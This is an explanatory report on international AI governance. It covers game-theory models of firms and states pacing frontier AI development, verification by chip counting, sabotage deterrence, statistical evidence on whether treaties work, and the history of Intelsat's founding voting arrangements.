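In September 2026, as some company leaders were calling for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each firm can choose any speed from a standstill to full speed and change it at any moment. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

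Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' models is at or below the threshold. Once that model is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the model gets further above the threshold. In the long run, pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

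One of the paper's examples shows how the model works. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If one paces while its rival races on, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1, since the rival's progress hurts it anyway. The firms compare these losses with the rate at which disasters would occur in a race:

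- Below 0.5, only racing is stable.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down, since the other may take the lead and keep going. The model does not predict which outcome they will reach. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, to 0.2 and 0.4 if the threshold rises at 80% of full speed, and more patient firms are also more willing to pace. But if AI models are already far above the threshold, the firms keep racing, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and the firms would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

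In the model so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, companies have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead during the delay, and its rival cannot close the gap afterwards because neither can go faster than full speed. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

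The longest delay at which pacing can last depends on the danger. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the firms discount the future at the example's rate of 3, the formula allows a delay of up to 0.61 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.6, it allows only 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but reducing the disaster rate by a third cuts the longest allowable delay to about a seventh. Outside the middle range, the delay doesn't affect whether pacing can last.

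Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their progress before release, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing information. In their model, teams choose how careful to be only once, so learning that the race is close only tempts them to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other, and the prospect of being seen deters cheating. Openness about progress is therefore more likely to help when an agreement that rivals could defend already exists.

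This would be harder in practice than in the model, where both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about the threshold, and a firm that wants to go faster can claim that its safety work is further along.

### Would the leader join?

A leader has the best outside option, so it is usually the hardest party to recruit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine its choice as part of a proposal for AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and that of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A state keeps to the agreement if

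(value of winning) × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning if it cheats first) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as the same choice, except that the leader starts with better odds. They say that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. With the values above, it would not join, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1. If winning were still worth 1.5, it would join if the risk were above about 17%.

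Their model counts a catastrophe as no worse than defeat. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a safe win is worth 2, an agreement 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A leader with an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe expects 0.85 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.15C = 1.36 − 0.15C from racing. It joins the agreement only if this is less than 1, which requires C to be above 2.4. The leader must therefore consider the drop from defeat to catastrophe larger than the drop from victory to defeat, which is 2.

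| Leader's chance of winning | Joins an agreement worth 1 if | Joins an agreement worth 1.2 if |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | always | always |
| 70% | C is above 1.27 | always |
| 80% | C is above 2.4 | C is above 1.07 |
| 90% | C is above 3.53 | C is above 2.2 |

If the leader has an even chance of winning, racing is worth at most 0.85 to it, so it joins the agreement at any value of C. Better terms also lower the value of C at which a leader joins. If the agreement is worth 1.2 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning, that leader joins once C exceeds about 1.07.

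The laggard would still gain from an agreement on these terms, which would leave it with 0.8, because racing is worth at most 0.34 to it. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a laggard could win over a reluctant leader with concessions. The concession gets the leader to sign, but both states may still be tempted to cheat later.

### How long a pause can last

Verification is useful only if the state that discovers cheating still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how much time that state would have. It starts from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

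In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when both countries pause. If it secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its earlier progress came from ideas spreading from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But the pause covers only research on more capable models, so both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower cheats, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

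Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a successful secret advance. At the start, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter the follower, because the expected payoff from a secret advance is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, roughly the same as from cooperating. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more.

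| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings per month, and the deal needs more than this after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the deal out from the start. If the responding country takes two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If the agreement also obliges the follower to match the leader's safety research, the limit rises to 25.5 months. All of these durations are well short of Plan A's five years.

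Similar rivals have less time to start an agreement. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could never begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. This is a problem for the United States and China, whose models are about seven months apart, though China has far less computing power.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism requires only that computing power keep growing. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would remove the mechanism, though China, which has far fewer chips, would probably object.

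Deterrence in this model also has limits. With a 32% chance of detection in time, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In a version with much higher risks, racing from the start brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The agreement then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. Higher risks make states keener to avoid a race, but also less willing to carry out the threat the agreement depends on.

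### What inspectors could check

The methods closest to being workable rely on counting chips. Frontier training is hard to hide because it uses many chips from few suppliers. States could declare their large data centres, register chips as they leave the factory and let inspectors check the declarations against the register. Gan lists declared computing power, chip counts and audited data centres among Plan A's checks, but leaves open how well they would work. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system of registration, factory oversight and tracking could grow fairly quickly, with national intelligence agencies looking for anything it missed.

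Counting chips does not show whether they are serving customers, training a stronger model or running safety research. Aarne and Petrie intend their special processors to solve this problem, but they think that existing commercial security designs would often be too weak to withstand a hostile state. Protection against physical tampering is particularly difficult because experts cannot verify it as rigorously as they can software or a chip's logic.

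Spot checks catch large frauds better than small ones. If inspectors took apart one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. But someone smuggling out a powerful model might need to tamper with only one chip.

Inspections may also expose unrelated military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance often reveals such secrets. The problem is worst for widely used technologies whose civilian and military uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman concede that this description fits AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They add that states could keep military work out of the data centres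 used for training. Their case would be weaker if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

### Could threats of sabotage replace enforcement?

A state that saw a rival pulling ahead could try to wreck the rival's data centres, perhaps with a cyberattack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a balance based on such threats, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is appealing because it requires no court or treaty. It might also give governments a better response to cheating than restarting a race they fear.

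In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that the balance would last. For it to last, rivals would have to see each other's projects clearly and be able to damage them. Security would also need to keep out terrorists and criminals but not foreign governments. These conditions may roughly hold while training depends on huge clusters of chips, but that could change. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally coordinated halt, so they are not neutral about the alternatives. Katzke and Futerman also count attacks on data centres among the main dangers of a race.

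Governments that rely on sabotage still need verification, because they have to know what a rival is doing before they can decide to attack. The threat of sabotage may also make verification harder to get, because a list of data centres drawn up for inspectors is also a list of targets, and a country that expects an attack has a reason to hide or disperse its chips. Governments could perhaps use sabotage to punish a clear violation of an existing agreement, but if sabotage replaced the agreement, each government would decide for itself how much progress justified an attack.

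### Payoffs, governments and beliefs

All these models use assumed payoffs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The models can therefore counter the claim that racing is always rational, but they cannot show that the United States and China would gain from a pause now. Some of the assumptions also affect the results in known directions. Roussel and colleagues expect, for instance, that more competitors would make a pause harder and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier.

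The models of states also treat each state as a single actor and leave out the domestic bargaining that Putnam described. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

The most fragile assumption may be that both sides agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues give the two countries the same information and view of the risks, and acknowledge that real governments may differ. The leader with an 80% chance of winning believed that racing carried a 15% risk, and joined an agreement worth 1 if C was above 2.4. If it believed the risk was 5%, C would have to be above 10.4, and at 1% it would have to be above 58. A small concession would not make up for such a large difference. Someone would have to persuade the more sceptical government that the danger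 was real, and that government would have reason to be suspicious if the losing rival made the argument.

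## What statistical studies of treaties show

Modellers have to assume what governments want from an AI agreement, but researchers can measure what governments do after signing treaties on other subjects. Over 250,000 treaties exist. Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and colleagues made the first attempt to pool such measurements across all fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the journal PNAS in 2022.

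Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, describes a review of 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects in numbers. The researchers found these studies by going through 24,096 records from 11 databases. They sorted the treaties into six areas: trade and finance, security, human rights, the environment, shipping and the sea, and humanitarian crises. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no measurable effect overall in the other five areas.

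The team converted every result into a Z-statistic so that it could compare studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture. A Z-statistic is usually an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4, while an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 10 scores 1. The scores therefore depend on how precisely researchers can measure an effect as well as on its size. Trade agreements may score higher partly because governments record trade so thoroughly, but their effects do seem to be large. Averaged over many studies, membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is associated with about 23% more trade between two members.

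The team also examined four kinds of clause in treaties from the five weaker areas. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. Treaties negotiated among more countries also seemed to have less effect, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms until everyone could accept them.

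Some treaties appeared to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Its effects are very hard to evaluate, however, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, leaving almost no countries for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

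### States choose what they sign

The selection problem affects nearly every study of treaties, because governments choose whether to join. Suppose ten countries consider a treaty to close all coal power stations by 2035. Four already plan to do so, and they sign. The other six stay out and keep burning coal. In 2035 every signatory has complied and no other country has closed its plants, so the treaty appears to have worked, although it has changed nothing.

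States also decide what a treaty will require, so they may comply with it because it requires little of them. In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that states mostly complied with their treaties, with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was unimportant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that school orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestras may be making few mistakes because they switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

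Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade deal, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. To sustain a 5% cut, each must be ready to punish cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Longer punishments can sustain deeper cuts, but even the threat of ending the deal forever sustains a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

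Their historical evidence fits this pattern fairly well. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let the Soviets finish those under construction. The Americans were building no more of them at the time. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and an Italian and a Japanese cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper cuts. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, but a WTO ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

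The weak point in these studies is the baseline, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude. The deep cuts in nuclear arsenals around 1990 came with little provision for enforcement, which seems to count against their argument. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. That may well be right, but it shows that changing the baseline can easily make a deep treaty count as shallow.

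Their argument gives a reason to expect Hoffman's result on enforcement but also to be wary of it, because governments that accept sanctions for breaking a treaty may be the ones that already intend to keep it.

### The dispute over IMF commitments

The most careful attempt to separate a treaty's effect from selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts it promises, among other things, to let residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. Members choose when to accept, so researchers can compare countries before and after they accept.

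In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons tested whether governments that had promised by treaty not to restrict payments kept that promise, using records on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Allowing for economic conditions, she found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to restrict payments. She argued that signing puts a government's reputation at stake, which gives it more reason to keep the promise.

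von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and noticed that much of the change came before the signature. In the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF generally pressed members to remove restrictions first and to sign afterwards. Comparing signatories with others is therefore like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it.

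She then estimated a model with one equation for whether a country signs and separate equations for whether signatories and non-signatories restrict payments. If countries that are unexpectedly keen to sign also restrict payments less often than expected, the model attributes the overlap to an unmeasured trait, such as a belief in open markets, and subtracts it from the treaty's estimated effect. The remaining effect was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost zero after that.

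| Comparison | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| All signatory years against all other years, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons, adjusting for measured conditions | up to 27 points |
| von Stein, also adjusting for unmeasured traits | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing matched countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |

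Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, where they argued that a treaty can both select willing countries and restrain them later, when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient. A government might also change its policy early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change. They also found that one of the model's variables identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they removed only the correction for unmeasured traits, the effect rose by just 4 points or so. Most of the gap between the two results came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions.

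Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, so they compared 66 countries that signed with similar countries in periods when those countries did not sign. Matches had to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar incomes, reserves and trade policies. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, these signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches (95% confidence interval: 4 to 43 points).

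Matching cannot rule out differences that nobody measured, and the interval is wide. The matched signatories also seem unusual. In one version of the data, about two-thirds of them still had restrictions the year before they signed, and these are the countries that signing could change most. The IMF seldom let a country sign with restrictions in place, so some of the effect may come from that entry condition rather than from later fear of breaking a promise. Still, even the smallest estimates leave some effect in the first year or so. By those estimates, a country that had recently lifted its restrictions had an 11% chance of bringing them back if it had signed and a 24% chance if it had not.

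von Stein's own conclusion is more encouraging than her numbers suggest. If joining requires costly changes first, then a country that joins has shown its partners that it is serious. A strict entry test for an AI agreement could help in the same way with information asymmetry, because a government that opened its data centres before signing would reveal more about its intentions than one that merely signed.

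### Leaving

In a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 70% let members withdraw, on terms that vary a lot. A country can leave the IMF at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but could not do so until November 2020, the day after a presidential election. It rejoined in February 2021 under the new president.

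In theory, states should be more willing to join a treaty if they can leave when circumstances change or other members go. A long notice period should also help, since it stops partners from leaving suddenly to exploit those who stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out this reasoning for environmental treaties, drawing partly on Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI treaty, which would be short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

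Countries rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914, or between four and five a year worldwide. It describes these exits as damaging and often temporary, and as a way for governments to press for changes in an organisation.

The recent American withdrawals are on a much larger scale. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). The review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026 on withdrawing from bodies and treaties "Contrary to the Interests of the United States" (cited in the 2026 United Nations University edition of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's brief). The announced withdrawals cover dozens of organisations.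 Even two dozen would equal about five years of exits by all countries at the historical average. Some may be bargaining moves, or a later president may reverse them, as happened with the Paris agreement. But a government negotiating an AI treaty with the United States now has good reason to ask how long the country will stay in it.

### Do powerful states get special treatment?

Most of this research provides little evidence about powerful states. In one of Simmons and Hopkins's matched samples, the countries that signed Article VIII had an average income of about $2,000 per person. A poor country that needs foreign lenders may care about its reputation in a way that the United States or China would not.

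None of these studies measures whether power makes a state less likely to join. Counting memberships would not settle the question, because a powerful state can shape a treaty before signing and so may join many treaties that already suit it. The evidence on leaving is also indirect. Organisations usually survive when members withdraw, though losing a founding member can make them end sooner. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation is if anything more likely to survive, often because it reforms or the state returns. This suggests that powerful states can use withdrawal to get changes, but it doesn't show that they withdraw more often.

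The evidence on how power affects an organisation's rules is better. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. These organisations decide unanimously, by majority, or by weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to their payments or their use of the institution. Exit clauses were more common where members could be outvoted, especially under weighted voting. Daßler and colleagues think that weaker states demand the right to leave as insurance against stronger ones. In their model, the clause protects weaker states even if no state uses it, because the dominant members restrain themselves to stop others from leaving. A count of exits would therefore miss its effect.

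On this account, powerful states may get more control over how the obligations change, while weaker members get a way out. The powerful states' own obligations are not necessarily lighter. The statistics are consistent with that bargain, though they do not show which states asked for which terms. A rich country can also fear being outvoted if its views are far from those of the other members.

### From tariffs to training runs

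Trade treaties have the best record, but a limit on AI training would lack some of the features that help them work. Exporters notice a new foreign tariff immediately and complain to their governments, which can raise tariffs against that one country. A secret training run would have no such victims to report it, and the other signatories could not punish a country that cheats by making only that country less safe. The trade results are probably a better guide to agreements on chip supplies or market access, because members can exclude a country that cheats. A limit on training is more like security and environmental treaties, for which Hoffman's team found no measurable effect on average.

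The average includes many treaties with no penalties, so a well-enforced treaty might do better. Some of the other findings favour an AI agreement, since only a few countries need to negotiate a limit on frontier models. The result on oversight and transparency is more worrying for plans that rely mainly on inspection, although a committee that reads governments' reports is very different from inspectors counting chips. Downs and colleagues note that American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking some of the naval treaty's rules, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

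Researchers cannot yet run this kind of study on AI agreements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is a rare example of a treaty. Even with more treaties, researchers would need to know how much each one required. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. If a ceiling were set above every developer's plans, all of them would comply without changing anything, and researchers would struggle to detect this because developers generally keep their plans secret.

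## Intelsat: the United States shares control of satellite communications

Intelsat was the international organisation that owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States set it up in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries, none of which could yet launch such satellites. The United States had the technology and money to go ahead alone, so it could do far better without an agreement than any of its partners could. It still gave them part of the ownership, a say in important decisions and a promise to renegotiate the terms within a few years.

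Forethought, a research organisation, thinks an international project to build advanced AI could copy Intelsat, so its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this history in detail. American government documents from the 1960s support most of the paper's account but complicate parts of it.

### Why the Americans wanted partners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both in May. The United States was already ahead in communications satellites, so the network was likely to bring an early victory. In *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Kennedy presented the network as a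 sign that the American economic and political system could keep pace with a changing world.

Much of the intended audience lived in developing countries, which the United States hoped to keep from becoming communist. A network that the Americans imposed on them would have been poor propaganda. According to Grosselin in the Space Force Journal, the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson administrations put cooperation with other countries, especially newly independent ones, ahead of short-term profit.

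The market would probably have produced a different system. AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators in the summer of 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites. Unlike geostationary satellites, which circle the earth once a day and stay above the same spot, these move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. American officials feared a private monopoly that would connect rich countries and leave the rest to the Soviet Union.

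The United States also needed other countries' cooperation. A telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments decided who could build one on their territory. Satellites also need radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by a vote in which each country had one vote. Acting alone was therefore a somewhat worse option for the United States than its technology suggested, much as Krasner found for radio in general.

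Still, nobody forced the United States to share control. Forethought points out that it committed itself to an international system before consulting any foreign government and without a serious plan for how the system would work. Its motives were also self-interested. A February 1964 position paper, reprinted in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, lists among US aims a single commercial system, with no competitors, that would reflect American political and technological leadership.

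### What the companies got

American government departments disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could handle the diplomacy, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress compromised on a private, for-profit company under government supervision, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT).

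The Act reserved half of COMSAT's shares for telecommunications carriers such as AT&T and offered the rest to the public. Each group elected six of the 15 directors and the president appointed three. No carrier could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not choose all six of the carriers' directors even if it bought a large stake. The president would supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, but a former State Department official told the COMSAT History Project that one issue in a Senate filibuster against the bill was whether it protected American foreign policy interests well enough.

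Equipment makers benefited from the compromise. Other companies had told regulators that they favoured joint ownership and rules to prevent a monopoly, and the Act called for as much competition as possible in supplying the system. Pelton (2025) recalls that Intelsat bought its satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace. For these firms, Intelsat was a large new customer that AT&T did not control.

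Renting channels to the Europeans would have left the United States with the most control, and COMSAT wanted to negotiate with them one country at a time. It also hoped to have the American military as a customer. Early in 1964 COMSAT and the Defense Department discussed a shared system of 24 satellites, with half the capacity for the American government. European governments called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to take part in any such system. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that it would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical. The armed forces eventually built separate systems, which removed the most sensitive uses from the shared project.

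The government probably steered the choice of geostationary satellites less deliberately than Forethought suggests. Forethought presents that choice as a success for American policy, and says the military also wanted these satellites because they needed only simple ground stations. But State Department papers show that in February 1964 COMSAT had not yet chosen between geostationary and medium-altitude satellites. The Defense Department's own plan was for medium-altitude satellites, and a congressman who had held hearings on the subject warned that a geostationary system would not meet military specifications.

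### The bargain of 1964

The United States kept the first negotiations small because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays at the United Nations and developing countries to demand one vote each. The Europeans formed a conference of 22 governments and told the Americans that they were "determined to negotiate in common". American negotiators insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

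The result was an interim agreement signed in August 1964. Each member had votes equal to its quota, which was also its share of the costs and ownership. The negotiators based quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, including those to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American figure.

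The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States a quota of 61.0%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. At an estimated total cost of $200 million, the American share was $122 million and the British share $16.8 million.

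New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but their combined original quotas could not exceed 17%. The founders would therefore always keep at least 83% of what they started with. For the United States this meant 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, which matches the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. (Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1%, probably a slip, since diluting that by 17% would leave 49.9% and no majority.)

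The United States started with 61% of the vote, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. But for 14 kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the rates that users paid, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore initially needed a total of 73.5%. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for choosing the type of satellite for basic global coverage, and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to achieve that coverage.

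| Members in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision | Same decision after 60 days, where the lower margin applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | passes | fails | fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | passes | fails | fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | passes | fails | passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | passes | passes | passes |
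| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | fails | fails | fails |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5% of the votes, just enough that if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay the building of the network but not stop it. Britain's 8.4% was slightly too little to do the same on its own. The United States could block any decision, but it always needed some European votes to pass other major ones, such as those on user charges.

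The margins stayed at 12.5 and 8.5 points as new members joined and the founders' quotas shrank. If the newcomers had taken their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had only about 7.1%, and the United States would have needed another supporter. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. That might mean the thresholds hardly mattered, or that members used them to judge what was worth proposing.

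COMSAT both held the American votes and managed the system. It drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, ran the network and chose contractors, though the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. The treaty required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price. It was to spread contracts among members, roughly in proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This rule favoured American manufacturers because they were ahead, although it did not name them.

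The patent rules gave the Europeans something in return. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own satellite network, and the rule excluded rockets altogether. Contractors also had to disclose the technical data. A French company could therefore learn how to build part of an Intelsat satellite, but the treaty did not give it free use of the same invention in a rival French satellite. Forethought's summary overstates the transfer by listing free access to all inventions and data among the benefits of membership.

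The agreement needed little outside enforcement. Ground stations could use the satellites only with the committee's approval, and a member that stopped paying could lose its rights and eventually its membership. Any country could leave on three months' notice, though it still had to pay its share of contracts already signed.

### Why Europe accepted and America agreed to renegotiate

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they did not have the technology. The State Department position paper estimated that they would need several years at best to launch communications satellites on their own rockets, and many more to compete. France and West Germany launched their first communications satellite in 1974, on an American rocket, and the European Space Agency did not have its own launcher until 1979. Without joining, the Europeans would have had to rent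 channels from the Americans or go without. Joining in 1964 gave them access to some of the technology and a vote on how the system developed.

They also had reasons to bargain hard. Several countries had undersea cables and radio networks, often left over from their empires, that satellites might displace. According to a memorandum by Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, the British and French governments saw keeping Europe united as politically very important. By negotiating together, they could at least prevent the Americans from making a series of easy bilateral deals.

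The Europeans most wanted an assurance that American control would not last. The position paper predicted that they would demand this in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim system. It also said that American bargaining power might be at its peak while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. Both sides expected that monopoly to fade. The United States wanted control over the early technical choices and a working network as soon as possible, before the transatlantic telephone companies committed to more cables. It cared less about control ten years later, so it offered to renegotiate.

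This is close to the bargain Ikenberry described, in which a leader gives up some future power while others will still offer something in return. But the Americans conceded less than it seems. The treaty set January 1970 as the target for permanent terms, but the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. Delay therefore favoured the United States, and its negotiators had hoped to keep the interim arrangements as long as they could.

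### Losing control

The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT's role as manager ended in stages by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while weighted voting continued in the bodies that ran the business. The members also replaced the ban on separate satellite systems with a procedure for setting them up.

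Separate satellite systems had been the most controversial issue in the talks, according to Snow, an economist who studied Intelsat. In 1964 a credible competitor had seemed unlikely. By the end of the decade, Canada and Indonesia were developing domestic systems, and European and Arab governments were considering regional ones. Members could now imagine leaving Intelsat, or at least sending some of their traffic through another system.

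In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy (2017) attributes such changes to competition between institutions. An institution has to adjust to its members' demands or risk losing them if they have a good alternative, but the countries in control can refuse if they don't. Lipscy tests the theory on Intelsat and other bodies, including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the organisation that manages internet addresses.

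Intelsat's history fits this fairly well, at least up to 1973. The Europeans accepted an American majority when they had no alternative, and ended it as they began to expect alternatives. It is hard to say how much the alternatives alone affected the outcome, because the United States had already promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and Europe still had no rocket of its own in 1973. A 1965 American directive had even barred communications satellites outside Intelsat from being launched from the United States. The Europeans were bargaining with an outside option they expected to have, and the Americans evidently took it seriously.

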